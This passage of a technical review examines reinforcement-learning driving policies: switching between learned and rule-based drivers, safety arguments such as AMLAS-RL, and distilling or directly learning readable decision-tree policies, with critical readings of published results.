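*Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also reports road tests in complex traffic, with a car that switches between two learned policies. The first policy learns from a person who supervises the car and takes over when necessary. In training, the person's action receives a value of +1 and the action it replaced a value of −1. Human drivers can be too cautious, for example staying behind a slow vehicle they could overtake, so a second policy then learns from ordinary rewards. The networks predict a range of possible future rewards for each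 action instead of a single Q-value, and the program uses this range to choose which policy to use.

Since neither policy is rule-based, these tests support switching by confidence but not the use of a rule-based driver as the fallback. Li and colleagues also give an upper limit on the risk of failure during the supervised phase. Leaving out a smaller term, it is

(ε + κ) / (1 − γ)

where ε is the probability that the person chooses an unsafe action and κ the probability that the person fails to correct one. If both are 0.001 and γ is 0.99, the limit is 0.2. Even a very attentive supervisor therefore provides only a loose guarantee over a long drive.

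The chip maker NVIDIA describes a dual-stack design in its production software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, a car that people can buy. An end-to-end network drives, and a classical safety stack runs beside it. This description does not show how well the safety stack works. To judge that, an independent body would need to know how often the stack intervenes, how often it should have intervened, and how many collisions occur with and without it. The CLA may not be an example of reinforcement learning on the road, because a safety stack can also supervise a network that learned only by imitating human drivers.

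### Switching too late, or too often

A rule-based driver can take over only if it can still handle the car's situation. In the highway scene, suppose the learned driver keeps its speed and the leader brakes at 8 m/s². The controlled car can brake at 6 m/s², so it must start braking within about 1.1 seconds. If the switching rule needs 0.5 seconds to detect the danger and the rule-based driver needs another 0.8 seconds to plan and apply the brakes, the car travels 39 m before braking and 75 m while braking, or 114 m in total. The leader stops at 109 m, so the car hits it at almost 8 m/s because the rule-based driver, though it responded correctly, got control too late.

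Aksjonov and Kyrki's rule can also be late because it assumes that both cars keep their current speed. Suppose the oncoming car is 40 m from the crossing point at 10 m/s and the controlled car is 14 m away at 7 m/s. The oncoming car would arrive in 4 seconds and the controlled car in 2, so with a threshold of 1.5 seconds between arrivals, the controlled car is allowed to go first. But if the oncoming driver accelerates at 3 m/s², that car arrives in 2.8 seconds, only 0.8 seconds after the controlled car. By the time the rule detects the change, the controlled car may already be in the other lane, where braking is the wrong response.

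Zhou and colleagues' training target reduces this problem, because a learned action should get a low Q-value if the planner can't recover from it. But the networks can learn this only from situations that occurred in training.

The two drivers may also have incompatible plans. The learned driver may begin to overtake when the rule-based one would brake and stay in lane. If control changes halfway, the car can end up between two lanes, and control may switch back a moment later if one network's vote changes. Zhou and colleagues start each new trajectory from the position, speed and acceleration of the previous one, which prevents sudden movements but doesn't determine whether the car should finish overtaking.

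A designer could make the car stay with one driver for a minimum time, but that would delay a switch in an emergency. A safer version would delay only the switch back to the learned driver. The rule-based driver could then take control at any time but would have to keep it for a few seconds. It would still need a plan for every stage of a lane change, not only for driving in lane.

HyLEAR avoids such changes of control by giving each driver a fixed part of the task, but their choices can still conflict. For example, the planner may choose a path around a pedestrian that is safe only at low speed, and the network may then accelerate the car.

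### When both drivers miss the same car

Pairing a rule-based driver with a learned one offers much less protection if both use the same perception software. Suppose each driver makes a dangerous mistake at one junction in 1,000. If the mistakes are independent, both drivers fail at the same junction one time in a million. But if the shared software misses an oncoming car at one junction in 10,000, both drivers get the same wrong information, and joint failures become about 100 times as common.

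None of the simulated systems tests this case. Aksjonov and Kyrki leave out perception, and their network and switching rule use the same positions and speeds. Gupta and Klusch give the car the exact position of every pedestrian it can see and leave sensor noise for future work.

Voting doesn't catch sensor errors either, and Zhou and colleagues separate these from uncertainty about the policy. All ten networks receive the same list of vehicles, so they may all rate an apparently empty junction as safe with high confidence, and the planner would also rate it as safe.

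The rule-based driver could have its own sensors and software, such as a radar that detects obstacles without the camera network. The two systems would then share fewer errors, though heavy rain or a parked lorry might still affect both. Engineers would have to decide what the car does when only one system reports an obstacle. If the car always brakes, false alarms will cause unnecessary stops. If it waits for both systems to agree, the second adds no protection when the first misses a car.

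### Building a safety argument

Test results alone don't explain why a car should be safe enough to use. A safety case is a structured argument that links each safety claim to evidence and states the conditions under which it holds. AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems, is a method for building such arguments for learned components. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, adapted it to reinforcement learning under the name AMLAS-RL. It has six stages:

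1. Engineers describe the vehicle and its surroundings, and assign safety requirements to the learned component.
2. They translate these into requirements that the learning team can work with.
3. They plan the training and the tests, including what the simulator must reproduce. A separate team writes a verification plan that the developers may not see.
4. The developers design the reward, train the policy and test it themselves.
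5. The separate team carries out its own tests and, where possible, formal checks.
6. Engineers test the policy in the complete system and record its errors.

Each stage produces part of the argument, and after a failure the engineers return to an earlier stage. Fixed datasets matter less than in the original AMLAS, because a reinforcement-learning policy creates its own data by acting.

Imrie and colleagues demonstrate the method on a small simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal while avoiding one obstacle and eight unsafe zones. The developers ran 1,000 tests, and the separate team ran 500 with random starting positions and 250 that began close to the obstacle.

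| | Requirement | Developers' tests | Random starts | Starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal | at least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Time steps in unsafe zones | at most 20 | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Hits the obstacle | at most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The policy passed the developers' tests and the random tests, but missed two of the three requirements when it started near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues therefore send it back to the planning stage. Independent, targeted tests are useful because this weakness did not show in the averages.

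Some of the passes are also uncertain. With 1,000 tests, a measured rate of 60.2% has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the true rate could be below 60%. The vehicle must also spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones on any mission, but the table gives only averages. Many missions could have exceeded that limit even with an average of 15.9.

For the formal check, the separate team used 5,000 further runs to build a simplified model of the vehicle and checked the requirements on it. The results were close to those of the random tests. However, the paper's formulas mix up the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so the first formula, read literally, requires the vehicle to crash in at least 60% of cases. The reported results evidently use the intended meaning, but a similar mistake in the safety case of a real car could undermine the evidence.

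The delivery vehicle has only one driver, the learned policy. Imrie and colleagues mention a safeguard that engineers might add to override the policy if problems appear in the last stage. For a car with two drivers, the argument would also have to cover the switch between them. Engineers would need evidence that the rule-based driver can recover from every situation in which it may receive control, that the switch happens early enough, and that the two drivers rarely fail for the same reason. Tests could start in the middle of a lane change or at the last moment when braking can still prevent a collision, which would be the equivalent of starting near the obstacle.

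This is harder if the car keeps learning on the road, as the Tsinghua developers intend. Every update changes the tested policy and may also change when the car switches between the two drivers. The evidence for the rule-based driver stays valid as long as its code and working conditions stay the same, but the engineers would have to retest the learned driver and the switch before releasing each update.

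## How is a trained network turned into readable rules?

A safeguard or a second driver limits what a learned policy can do, but the policy is still a network that nobody can read. Distillation trains a simpler, readable model to reproduce the network's decisions. This model is often a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no tests on the inputs that ends in an action. A small tree for the highway scene might first test whether the gap is below 50 m. If not, the car keeps its speed. If so, the tree tests whether the left lane is free, and the car changes lane if it is and brakes if it isn't. Each path through the tree is an if-then rule, so this tree has three rules.

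Developers start from a network because networks are easier to train by trial and error. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) compared trees trained with and without a teacher network on cart-pole, a standard exercise in balancing a pole on a moving cart. A tree distilled from a network scored all 200 points, while an older method that trains a tree directly scored only 104 after 200,000 attempts.

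### Why copying recorded decisions is not enough

The simplest form of distillation is to let the network drive, record each state and the action it chose, and fit a tree to the records. The tree copies most decisions correctly, but its few mistakes can take the car into situations that the records don't contain.

Suppose the network starts to brake gently at a gap of 50 m and matches the leader's speed when the gap reaches 30 m. The records then contain no gap below 30 m. If the tree brakes just as gently but starts at 45 m, the car ends up 25 m behind the leader, and nothing in the records determines what the tree does there. A wrong action at 25 m takes the car even further from the recorded situations.

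Li, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, cite an older result on how quickly such errors can grow:

J(tree) ≤ J(network) + T² · ε

J is the expected total cost of a drive with T decisions, and ε is the share of the network's own states in which the tree chooses a different action. If a drive has 100 decisions, each costing at most 1, and the tree differs in 1% of states, the extra cost can reach 100² × 0.01 = 100, which is the highest total possible for the drive. If mistakes had no effect on later states, the extra cost would be at most about 1. The formula describes the worst case, and many mistakes on a quiet road have no consequences.

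### VIPER, step by step

VIPER, the algorithm of Bastani and colleagues, lets the tree make its mistakes during training and then corrects them. It works in rounds:

1. In the first round the network drives. In every later round the newest tree drives.
2. For each state on these drives, the program records the action that the network would have chosen.
3. It adds these records to those from all earlier rounds.
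4. It draws a new training set from the collection, picking important states more often.
5. It fits a new tree to this set with CART, a standard algorithm that repeatedly looks for the test that best separates the actions.
6. After the last round, it compares all the trees and keeps the best one.

The first three steps come from an earlier method, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation). If the tree gets too close to the leader in one round, the next training set contains the network's decision at 25 m. This helps only if that decision is good. A network that keeps its distance has little recent experience at 25 m, so its choice there may be poor.

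The fourth step is VIPER's addition. It gives each state the weight

weight(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the future reward expected if the network chooses, and the minimum is the Q-value of the worst action. The weight is therefore the most that a single mistake in that state could cost. Here are two states with invented Q-values:

| State | Keep speed | Change left | Brake | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
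| Gap of 70 m | 10 | 9.8 | 9.7 | 0.3 |
| Gap of 12 m | −50 | 4 | 10 | 60 |

All three actions are almost equally good at 70 m, but keeping speed at 12 m ends in a crash. If both states occur equally often in the data, the program draws the 12 m state 200 times as often as the 70 m state, so the tree uses its limited number of tests mainly where a mistake has serious consequences.

Bastani and colleagues prove with a constructed example that judging policies by how often they agree with the network can favour the wrong one. One policy differs from the network only in the state where the network turns to collect its reward, and so earns nothing. Another differs almost everywhere but still earns nearly the full reward.

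In the video game Pong, the weighting made the trees much smaller. The table shows the number of nodes (tests and final actions) in the smallest tree that reached each score.

| Score (best possible: 21) | VIPER | DAgger without weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 nodes | 127 nodes |
| 20 | 127 nodes | 3,459 nodes |
| 21 | 769 nodes | 7,967 nodes |

Even VIPER's perfect tree has 385 rules, one for each final action. On half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, the tree needed 9,757 nodes to score 4,014 points, compared with the network's 4,189. A tree with only one test was enough for a version of cart-pole. Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because a solver can check them for errors without a person having to read every rule. None of their experiments involved driving.

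The weight has two weaknesses that would matter in a car. First, it depends on the worst action, even if the tree would hardly ever choose it. If the available actions include steering off the road, every state in the outermost lane gets a high weight, even when the traffic poses no danger. Second, the weight requires accurate Q-values for bad actions, and a policy trained with a mask may not have them.

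Policies trained with PPO have no Q-values, so VIPER uses the logarithm of each action's probability instead. If the likeliest action has a probability of 90% and the least likely 1%, the weight is ln(0.9 / 0.01), or about 4.5. If the probabilities are 40% and 25%, the weight is about 0.5. The weight measures how much more probable the network makes one action than another, not how much the choice affects the outcome.

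### Putting a price on each mistake

VIPER gives all mistakes in a state the same weight. At a gap of 12 m, changing left loses 6 points and keeping speed loses 60, but both get a weight of 60. In 2021, Li and colleagues proposed weighting each mistake by the points it loses. They calculated this loss from the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which is zero for the network's own choice and negative for a worse one.

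| Mistake | Plain copying | VIPER | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change left at 70 m | 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Brake at 70 m | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Change left at 12 m | 1 | 60 | 6 |
| Keep speed at 12 m | 1 | 60 | 60 |

Their method rests on an identity that reinforcement-learning researchers use to judge whether a changed policy improves on the old one:

return(tree) = return(network) + Σ ρ(s) · A(s, tree(s))

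Here ρ(s) is how often the tree visits state s, with later visits counting for less. The tree that loses the least advantage therefore has the highest return. But ρ depends on the tree, which doesn't exist yet, so Li and colleagues used the states the network visited when it drove. This approximation works only if the tree drives much like the network, which usually requires a large tree. For small trees, they added a penalty for every disagreement with the network, regardless of how much advantage it loses.

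One of their variants had the best result in 15 of 18 comparisons, which used trees of up to 63 nodes on three simple control tasks. However, they compared four variants with three other methods, and chose the penalty's size based on the returns it produced.

The Pong results are more convincing. With trees limited to a size of 80, the new method did about as well as the full VIPER while learning only from the network's games. When VIPER was also limited to those games, its score fell to −7.6, compared with 21. The new tree also stayed closer to the situations the network encountered. On a statistical measure of the difference, where zero means identical, it scored 0.09 and VIPER scored 0.34.

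Li and colleagues also ran the only test in this section in which a distilled policy steers a car around other road users. In their simulator, the car has to reach a destination while pedestrians walk at random. The policy receives about 200 numbers, including 64 laser distance measurements of the area ahead, and chooses among 11 steering and 11 throttle settings. The decision trees learned from 200,000 recorded decisions of a network trained with PPO.

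| Driver | Average return |
|---|---|
| Random actions | 8.45 |
| Tree, plain copying | 15.42 |
| Tree, VIPER weights, network's drives only | 15.55 |
| Tree, Li and colleagues, with penalty | 16.05 |
| Network | 16.57 |

The order fits the theory, but the differences are small. Each result has a reported spread of about 7 points, so a lead of 0.6 may be due to chance. The comparison leaves out the full VIPER, and it reports returns but not how often each driver hit a pedestrian.

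Learning only from recorded drives is useful when the network itself is unavailable. Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025) point out in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* that DAgger and VIPER need access to the network throughout training. A car's developer has that access, but an outside examiner may receive only logs. Their method distils such logs into a linear policy, which scores each action by a weighted sum of the inputs. It combines the advantage, a measure of how much better an action is than average in a given situation, with a penalty for differing from the network. They tested it on control tasks and financial trading, not on driving.

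### Slanted tests and formulas for continuous actions

A plain tree compares one input at a time with a fixed threshold, which is awkward for rules that relate two inputs. Under the two-second rule, for example, the car brakes if the gap is smaller than twice its speed, so the critical gap rises steadily from 40 m at 20 m/s to 80 m at 40 m/s. A plain tree can only approximate this line with steps. With four speed bands, it needs seven tests and is still wrong by up to 5 m. A single slanted test, gap − 2 × speed < 0, expresses the rule exactly.

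Each end point, or leaf, of a plain tree also holds a fixed action. If the action is an acceleration, the tree needs a separate leaf for every value, and the command jumps whenever the car crosses a threshold. A formula in the leaf avoids this. With acceleration = 0.1 × (gap − 2 × speed), a car at 30 m/s brakes at 1 m/s² when the gap is 50 m and at 2 m/s² when it is 40 m.

Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026), in *ORCAID*, combine slanted tests with formulas in the leaves. Their program builds the rules in five steps:

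1. It runs the network, groups similar states together, and creates new states by adding small random changes to the centre of each group. It then records the network's action in each new state. This prevents common situations from dominating the data.
2. It searches for the slanted test that divides the states so that one linear formula on each side fits the network's actions best. It tries many random tests first, then refines the best one if the fit is still poor.
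3. It repeats this on each side until a single formula fits well enough, and drops inputs that hardly improve the fit.
4. It merges neighbouring leaves if one formula serves both almost as well as two, and simplifies the conditions.
5. It lets the rules control the system, adds the states in which their action differs strongly from the network's, and trains again. It stops when the return no longer improves.

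For Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley, the program produced two rules that performed as well as the network. One sets the push to 0.8 × position + 0.4, with the inputs scaled to a common range. For a swinging pendulum, three slanted tests and four formulas fit on about a dozen lines, compared with more than 200 for a plain tree with a similar return.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues tested the method on nine control tasks, none of which involves traffic. They compared it with plain trees, which they also retrained on their own mistakes, and with Cubist, an established program that puts formulas in the leaves but tests one input at a time. In the table, the percentage is the return relative to the network's, and the number after it is the size of the rule set, counting the conditions and the numbers in the formulas.

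| Task | ORCAID | Plain tree | Cubist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 98% / 24 | 99% / 185 | 97% / 49 |
| Pendulum | 92% / 59 | 93% / 1,625 | 95% / 250 |
| Lunar Lander | 90% / 316 | 39% / 4,099 | 88% / 1,161 |
| Inverted Pendulum | 84% / 19 | 85% / 848 | 82% / 27 |
| Inverted Double Pendulum | 103% / 146 | 5% / 4,147 | 69% / 1,595 |
| Reacher (robot arm) | 80% / 457 | 56% / 3,328 | 81% / 4,820 |
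| Swimmer | 90% / 62 | 95% / 2,384 | 101% / 2,761 |
| Hopper | 89% / 720 | 17% / 4,238 | 86% / 850 |
| Half Cheetah | 78% / 3,215 | 47% / 6,032 | 85% / 7,500 |

ORCAID's rule sets were smaller than both alternatives on every task, but Cubist had a higher return on four of the nine. The size measure also overstates the size of plain trees, because it counts a test near the top once for every leaf below it. For example, the Mountain Car tree has a size of 185 but at most 63 nodes. A fourth method, RuleFit, combines simple rules with one overall formula. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, it reached 85% with a size of only 287.

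The rules become hard to read as the tasks grow. Half Cheetah has 17 inputs, and its rule set contains thousands of numbers. The Ford highway policy has 27 inputs. A single slanted test can also be hard to interpret. One Swimmer rule uses a weighted sum of five angle and speed measurements, which a reader can calculate without knowing what it represents. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues had six language models judge readability and left a study with people for later.

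ORCAID also ignores how serious a mistake is. Its fit depends on the squared difference between the network's action and the rules' action, so braking 1 m/s² too gently counts the same at a gap of 70 m as at 12 m. VIPER's weights could correct this, but they need Q-values or something equivalent, which ORCAID doesn't require.

The rules can reveal faults in the network. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues mirrored some of them, for example by applying a rule for one direction of movement to the opposite direction, and used the mirrored rules to override the network. If the return rises, the network hasn't fully learned that the task is symmetrical. On Lunar Lander, the best change raised the return by 8.2%. A similar test could show that a driving policy corrects a drift to the left more weakly than a drift to the right.

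### Pruning a tree that is too large

An engineer can also shorten a finished tree. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, compared three ways of doing this:

- Depth pruning cuts off everything below a chosen level and puts the most common action there.
- Impurity pruning replaces a branch with a single action if nearly all its training examples have that action. The measure is 1 − Σp², where p is each action's share. For 90% "keep speed" and 10% "brake", it is 1 − (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.18.
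- Adaptive pruning runs the policy, counts how often it reaches each node, and removes the least-used ones. It then measures the reward again. If the reward has fallen too far, the program restores the nodes and tries half of them at a time.

After each cut, the program also merges neighbouring leaves that have the same action, which doesn't change any decision.

Adaptive pruning limits how many points the tree may lose in each step and in total. Suppose the original tree earns 200 points, each step may lose at most 10, and the score may not fall below 160. The first pruned tree must then earn at least 190. If it earns 192, the next must earn at least 182, and so on down to 160.

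Ringer and Tokic started with trees of up to 1,024 leaves for ten versions of standard control tasks, again without driving. Adaptive pruning did best on most of them. Typically the reward held up for a while and then dropped sharply. These are some of the steps for a lunar lander with continuous controls:

| Leaves | Reward | Share of the network's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 89.8% |
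| 126 | 163.5 | 62.1% |
| 116 | 137.9 | 52.4% |
| 32 | 206.4 | 78.4% |
| 31 | 168.2 | 63.9% |

The tree with 32 leaves did better than one with 126, and removing one leaf from the smaller tree lowered its reward by 38 points. The rewards varied by 90 to 160 points within each measurement, so some of these differences are probably noise. An engineer who picks the best small tree from such a list should test it again on new runs, because its high score may have been due to luck.

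Pruning would be riskier in a car than in these tasks. The branch that handles the vehicle ahead braking at full force may be used once in 1,000 drives, so adaptive pruning would soon remove it. If the reward check covered only 100 drives, it would probably miss the loss. Impurity pruning has the same problem. If 5 of a node's 1,000 examples are emergency braking and the rest are "keep speed", the impurity is about 0.01, and the program may replace the whole branch with "keep speed". To prevent this, engineers could protect such branches from pruning or include enough emergencies in the test drives.

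### From a tree to a lookup table

Car makers already use a very simple kind of readable policy, the lookup table, to determine powertrain settings such as the gear. *Explainable reinforcement learning for powertrain control engineering* (Laflamme, Doppler and colleagues, 2025) explains that the industry keeps these tables because engineers can inspect and test them with their usual methods, and because ISO 26262, the standard for safety-related car software, makes no provision for machine learning.

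The researchers, some of whom work at Bosch, trained a PPO network to choose the gear of an automatic transmission. Every half second it receives the vehicle speed, the engine speed and the position of the accelerator pedal. Its reward is

R = −α · |v_target − v_actual| − fuel used

so it loses points for missing the target speed and for burning fuel, and α sets the balance between the two. The program then fits a tree of limited depth to the network's choices and converts the tree into a table.

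Laflamme and colleagues first tried to learn a table directly with Q-learning. It converged slowly because it had to learn each cell from separate experience. They also had to set the cell boundaries in advance, whereas a tree places them where the network switches from choosing one gear to another.

The tests used a simulated vehicle on standard driving cycles, which prescribe a speed for every moment. The benchmark was a gear-shifting table already optimised for fuel economy. According to Laflamme and colleagues, some trees outperformed it and were still small enough for a manageable table. Gear shifting is a real automotive task, but it involves no traffic, and the policy controls neither the car's direction nor its speed.

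A table for manoeuvres would be much larger. With three inputs and five thresholds on each, a full grid has 6³ = 216 cells. With the 27 inputs of the Ford policy and only one threshold on each, a full grid has 2²⁷, or about 134 million. Engineers would therefore have to keep the tree for traffic decisions or use far fewer inputs.

### Fidelity, return and size

Three measures describe a distilled policy. Fidelity is how closely its actions match the network's, measured by how often the two choose the same action or, for continuous actions, by the average squared difference between them. Return is the total reward the distilled policy earns when it is in control. Size is the number of nodes, leaves or coefficients, which is a rough measure of readability.

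High fidelity doesn't guarantee a high return. On the Inverted Double Pendulum, ORCAID and Cubist had the same average error, but ORCAID earned 103% of the network's return and Cubist earned 69%. Small errors at the wrong moment can make the pendulum fall.

A tree can also outscore the network it copies. In one of Ringer and Tokic's lunar-lander tasks, the unpruned tree earned 233 points and the network only 149. This difference makes it doubtful that the tree's rules explain what the network does.

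The most important measure depends on what the tree is for. If the tree replaces the network in the car, return and safety come first, and a disagreement with the network may even be an improvement. If the network keeps driving and the tree only explains it, fidelity is essential, because a rule that the network doesn't follow is misleading. A tree with 99% fidelity that decides once per second differs from the network about every 100 seconds. An engineer would need to know whether those differences occur on an empty road or just before a collision, so it would help to report fidelity separately for dangerous situations. It would also help to report it for the states that the tree reaches when it controls the car.

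Size is the least certain of the three. Ringer and Tokic note that a larger tree can be easier to read than a smaller one if its tests use familiar quantities. Any driver can understand "gap below 50 m", but not a weighted sum of five measurements.

### Why camera images resist this treatment

All these methods need inputs that are each meaningful on their own. A colour image with one million pixels consists of three million numbers, and a test such as "pixel 40,212 is darker than 0.3" has no meaning in terms of traffic. The same car also falls on different pixels when it moves slightly, so a tree would need separate branches for each position, making it large and unreadable.

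Bastani and colleagues avoided the problem in Pong by giving the network the screen image and the tree a few numbers extracted from it, such as the ball's position and speed. Each of the tree's training examples paired those numbers with the network's decision. Bastani and colleagues consider it reasonable to restrict the tree to such numbers in safety-critical systems.

A developer could do the same with an end-to-end driving model by giving the tree a list of vehicles, distances and speeds from separate perception software. The tree could then reproduce only decisions that depend on what is in the list. If the network brakes in response to brake lights or a child's ball rolling into the road, and the list contains neither, the tree will be fitted to some other pattern in the numbers that happens to match, and its rule may look sensible but give the wrong reason for braking. The tree also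 doesn't show how the network interprets the image, so an engineer can't use it to find out why the network missed a pedestrian.

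## Can readable driving rules be learned directly?

Distillation produces a tree from a trained network. A developer can instead train a readable policy directly, but this is difficult. In the cart-pole comparison by Bastani and colleagues, a tree trained directly by trial and error scored about half as much as one distilled from a network.

Readable driving rules are hard to learn directly, partly because a small change to a yes-or-no test often has no effect on the reward. Suppose a decision tree brakes whenever the gap is below 50 m. Raising the threshold to 51 m doesn't change what the car does when the gap is 70 m, so the reward stays the same and doesn't show the learning algorithm whether the change was an improvement.

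### Experts write the rules, and learning sets the numbers

Likmeta, Metelli and colleagues (2020), in *Combining reinforcement learning with rule-based controllers for transparent and general decision-making*, leave the form of the rules to experts and use reinforcement learning only for the numbers in them. An invented rule of this kind for the highway scene is:

`IF gap_ahead < θ₁ AND gap_behind_on_left > θ₂ THEN change_left ELSE keep_lane`

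The parameters are the two thresholds, θ₁ and θ₂. If θ₁ is 80 m and the left lane is free, the controlled car pulls out at once. If θ₁ is 50 m, it follows the leader for another four seconds before pulling out.

Likmeta and colleagues set the parameters with PGPE, short for policy gradients with parameter-based exploration. The algorithm keeps an average μ and a spread σ for each threshold, and repeats four steps:

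1. It draws a value for each threshold at random, close to the current average.
2. The car completes a whole drive with these values.
3. The program compares the total reward R with a typical reward b.
4. It moves each average towards values that did better than b and away from values that did worse.

In its simplest form, the last step is

change in μ = η · (R − b) · (θ − μ) / σ²

where η sets the step size. Suppose θ₁ has an average of 50 m and a spread of 10 m. A drive with 60 m earns 8 points and a drive with 40 m earns 5, so b is 6.5. Both drives give 1.5 × 10 / 100 = 0.15 in favour of a larger threshold. With η at 20, the average rises by 3 m to 53 m. The program adjusts the spread in a similar way.

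Most policy-gradient methods try a random action at every step. PGPE instead tries a random rule for a whole drive, so it doesn't need to calculate how a small change in a threshold would affect a single action.

Likmeta and colleagues wanted rules that still show why the car made a decision but work better than hand-written rules when the car has several objectives at once. They compared their method with hand-written rules and ordinary reinforcement learning in simulations of a highway, an intersection and a roundabout.

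The safety of the learned numbers depends on the reward and the training drives, which may not include a rare crash. But engineers can check and restrict these numbers, unlike the weights in a neural network. If training sets θ₂ to 15 m, an engineer can see in the finished rule that this is too short. Engineers can also forbid such values before training starts.

Learned thresholds are as sensitive to noisy measurements as hand-written ones. In the master's thesis *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, which one of Likmeta's co-authors supervised, Lucente lists driving comfort and robustness to sensor noise among the field's next problems.

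Experts also need to know which rules are worth writing, and trained networks can give them ideas. In *Unified Automatic Control of Vehicular Systems with Reinforcement Learning* (2022), researchers watched videos of each network's driving, studied diagrams of the vehicles' positions over time, and noted what the network did at several traffic densities. They then distilled that behaviour by hand into a simple rule and optimised its one or two parameters. The rules could use any information in the simulator, while the networks could use only what they observed, so a rule may outperform its network because it uses better information.

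### Trees that learn by gradient

In *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2022), Paleja, Niu and colleagues have the program learn what each rule tests as well as the numbers in it. Each leaf of their interpretable continuous control trees has a short formula that gives an acceleration or a steering angle. ORCAID's rules look similar, but ORCAID fits them to a network's decisions, while control trees learn from the reward.

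The method builds on soft trees, in which each test produces a number between 0 and 1 instead of "yes" or "no":

y = 1 / (1 + exp(−α · (w·x − b)))

Here x is the list of inputs, w gives each input a weight, b is the threshold and α is the steepness. The tree follows both branches and mixes their actions, and y is the "yes" branch's share of the mix.

For example, if a test checks for a gap above 50 m and α is 0.1, then y is 0.88 at a gap of 70 m. If the "yes" leaf holds the speed and the "no" leaf brakes at 3 m/s², the car brakes at (1 − 0.88) × 3 = 0.36 m/s². Raising the threshold to 51 m increases the braking to 0.39 m/s². Because every small change in the threshold now has a small effect on the braking, a gradient method can compute which way to move the threshold.

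Soft trees are hard to read because every test can use all the inputs and every leaf affects the action. Earlier researchers therefore converted the tree after training, keeping only the input with the largest weight in each test and making the answer a strict yes or no. The converted tree was a different policy from the trained one. Paleja, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured the effect on performance in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control*, an extended study with co-authors from Ford. On a lane-keeping task, conversion reduced a soft tree's return from 465 to about −43,500. On three other driving tasks, it reduced the return by between 44% and 69%.

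Control trees avoid this by making the conversion part of every training step:

1. In each test, the program uses only the input with the largest weight.
2. It compares that input with the threshold and follows one branch.
3. In the leaf, it calculates the action from a formula with a fixed, small number of inputs.
4. After the reward arrives, it adjusts all the weights as though the choices had been soft.

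Suppose a test has a weight of 2 for the gap and 1 for the speed. The car drives with a test on the gap alone. When the program adjusts the weights, it treats the choice as 73% gap and 27% speed, so the weight for speed can still grow and may later overtake the weight for the gap. The gradient is only approximate, because it is computed from this soft version of the tree and not from the version that drives the car. However, the tree that engineers read afterwards is exactly the one that earned the reward.

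One of the published trees controls the landing of a simulated spacecraft, and each of its leaf formulas uses one input. One path applies when the left leg is off the ground, the horizontal speed is above −0.07 m/s and the craft isn't rotating in the negative direction. It sets the main engine's thrust to 2.1 × angle + 0.2 and the side engines' thrust to 9.8 × angle − 0.5. An engineer can work out what such a rule does in an awkward case, or change a threshold by hand.

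### Four driving scenarios

Paleja and colleagues tested the trees on four simulated driving tasks:

- In lane-keeping, the policy steers a car along a curving lane. It receives 12 numbers about the lane and the car's movement.
- On the single-lane ring, the policy controls the acceleration of one car among 21 simulated human drivers and tries to keep the traffic flowing evenly.
- On the multi-lane ring, it also changes lanes, and the other traffic is less regular.
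- On the figure-8, the road crosses itself, so the cars have to pass through the crossing without disrupting the flow.

The control trees in the table have 16 leaves, and each leaf has a formula with two inputs. The distilled trees have 16 to 31 leaves, each with a fixed action, and learned to copy the large network through DAgger, in which the tree drives and the network corrects it. Each entry gives the average return and then the number of parameters.

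| Scenario | Control tree | Medium network | Large network | Distilled tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane-keeping | 458.5 / 125 | 467.9 / 407 | 478.2 / 69,377 | 395.2 / 46 |
| Single-lane ring | 121.9 / 125 | 121.8 / 709 | 121.7 / 77,569 | 121.5 / 46 |
| Multi-lane ring | 1,280.4 / 205 | 1,239.5 / 3,266 | 1,011.9 / 83,458 | 1,249.4 / 122 |
| Figure-8 | 1,088.6 / 125 | 1,077.7 / 1,021 | 1,104.3 / 73,473 | 1,113.8 / 46 |

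The control trees came within about 4% of the best network in every environment and beat all the networks on the multi-lane ring, which is a strong result for a policy with 15 yes-or-no tests.

The headline figures are less solid. Paleja and colleagues report a gain of up to 33% over networks, with 300 to 600 times fewer parameters. The 33% is the trees' gain on the multi-lane ring over the average of three networks of different sizes. Over the best of the three, the gain is about 3%. The large network's results varied widely across its five training runs, which suggests that some failed. The parameter reduction is also measured against this large network. The medium network did better with only 16 times as many parameters as the tree.

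Only the control trees had formulas in their leaves, so these results don't show that direct learning beats distillation either. Paleja and colleagues also trained control trees with fixed actions, which allow a fairer comparison. The table gives returns with standard errors.

| Scenario | Learned directly, fixed actions | Distilled, fixed actions |
|---|---|---|
| Lane-keeping | 374.2 ± 55.8 | 395.2 ± 13.8 |
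| Single-lane ring | 120.5 ± 0.5 | 121.5 ± 0.01 |
| Multi-lane ring | 1,271.7 ± 4.1 | 1,249.4 ± 3.4 |
| Figure-8 | 1,003.8 ± 27.2 | 1,113.8 ± 9.5 |

Direct learning was slightly better on the multi-lane ring, and distillation was clearly better on the figure-8. The control tree's lead in lane-keeping in the first table therefore seems to come from its formulas and not from how it was trained. A distilled tree with formulas might have done just as well, but the study didn't include one.

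On three of the four tasks, distillation worked well only when the tree could learn from its own mistakes. Trees that only copied recorded decisions did badly on those tasks, even with 256 leaves. In lane-keeping, for example, copying gave a return of −359. On the fourth task, the single-lane ring, a tree trained by copying with 32 leaves had the highest return of any policy, 123.2.

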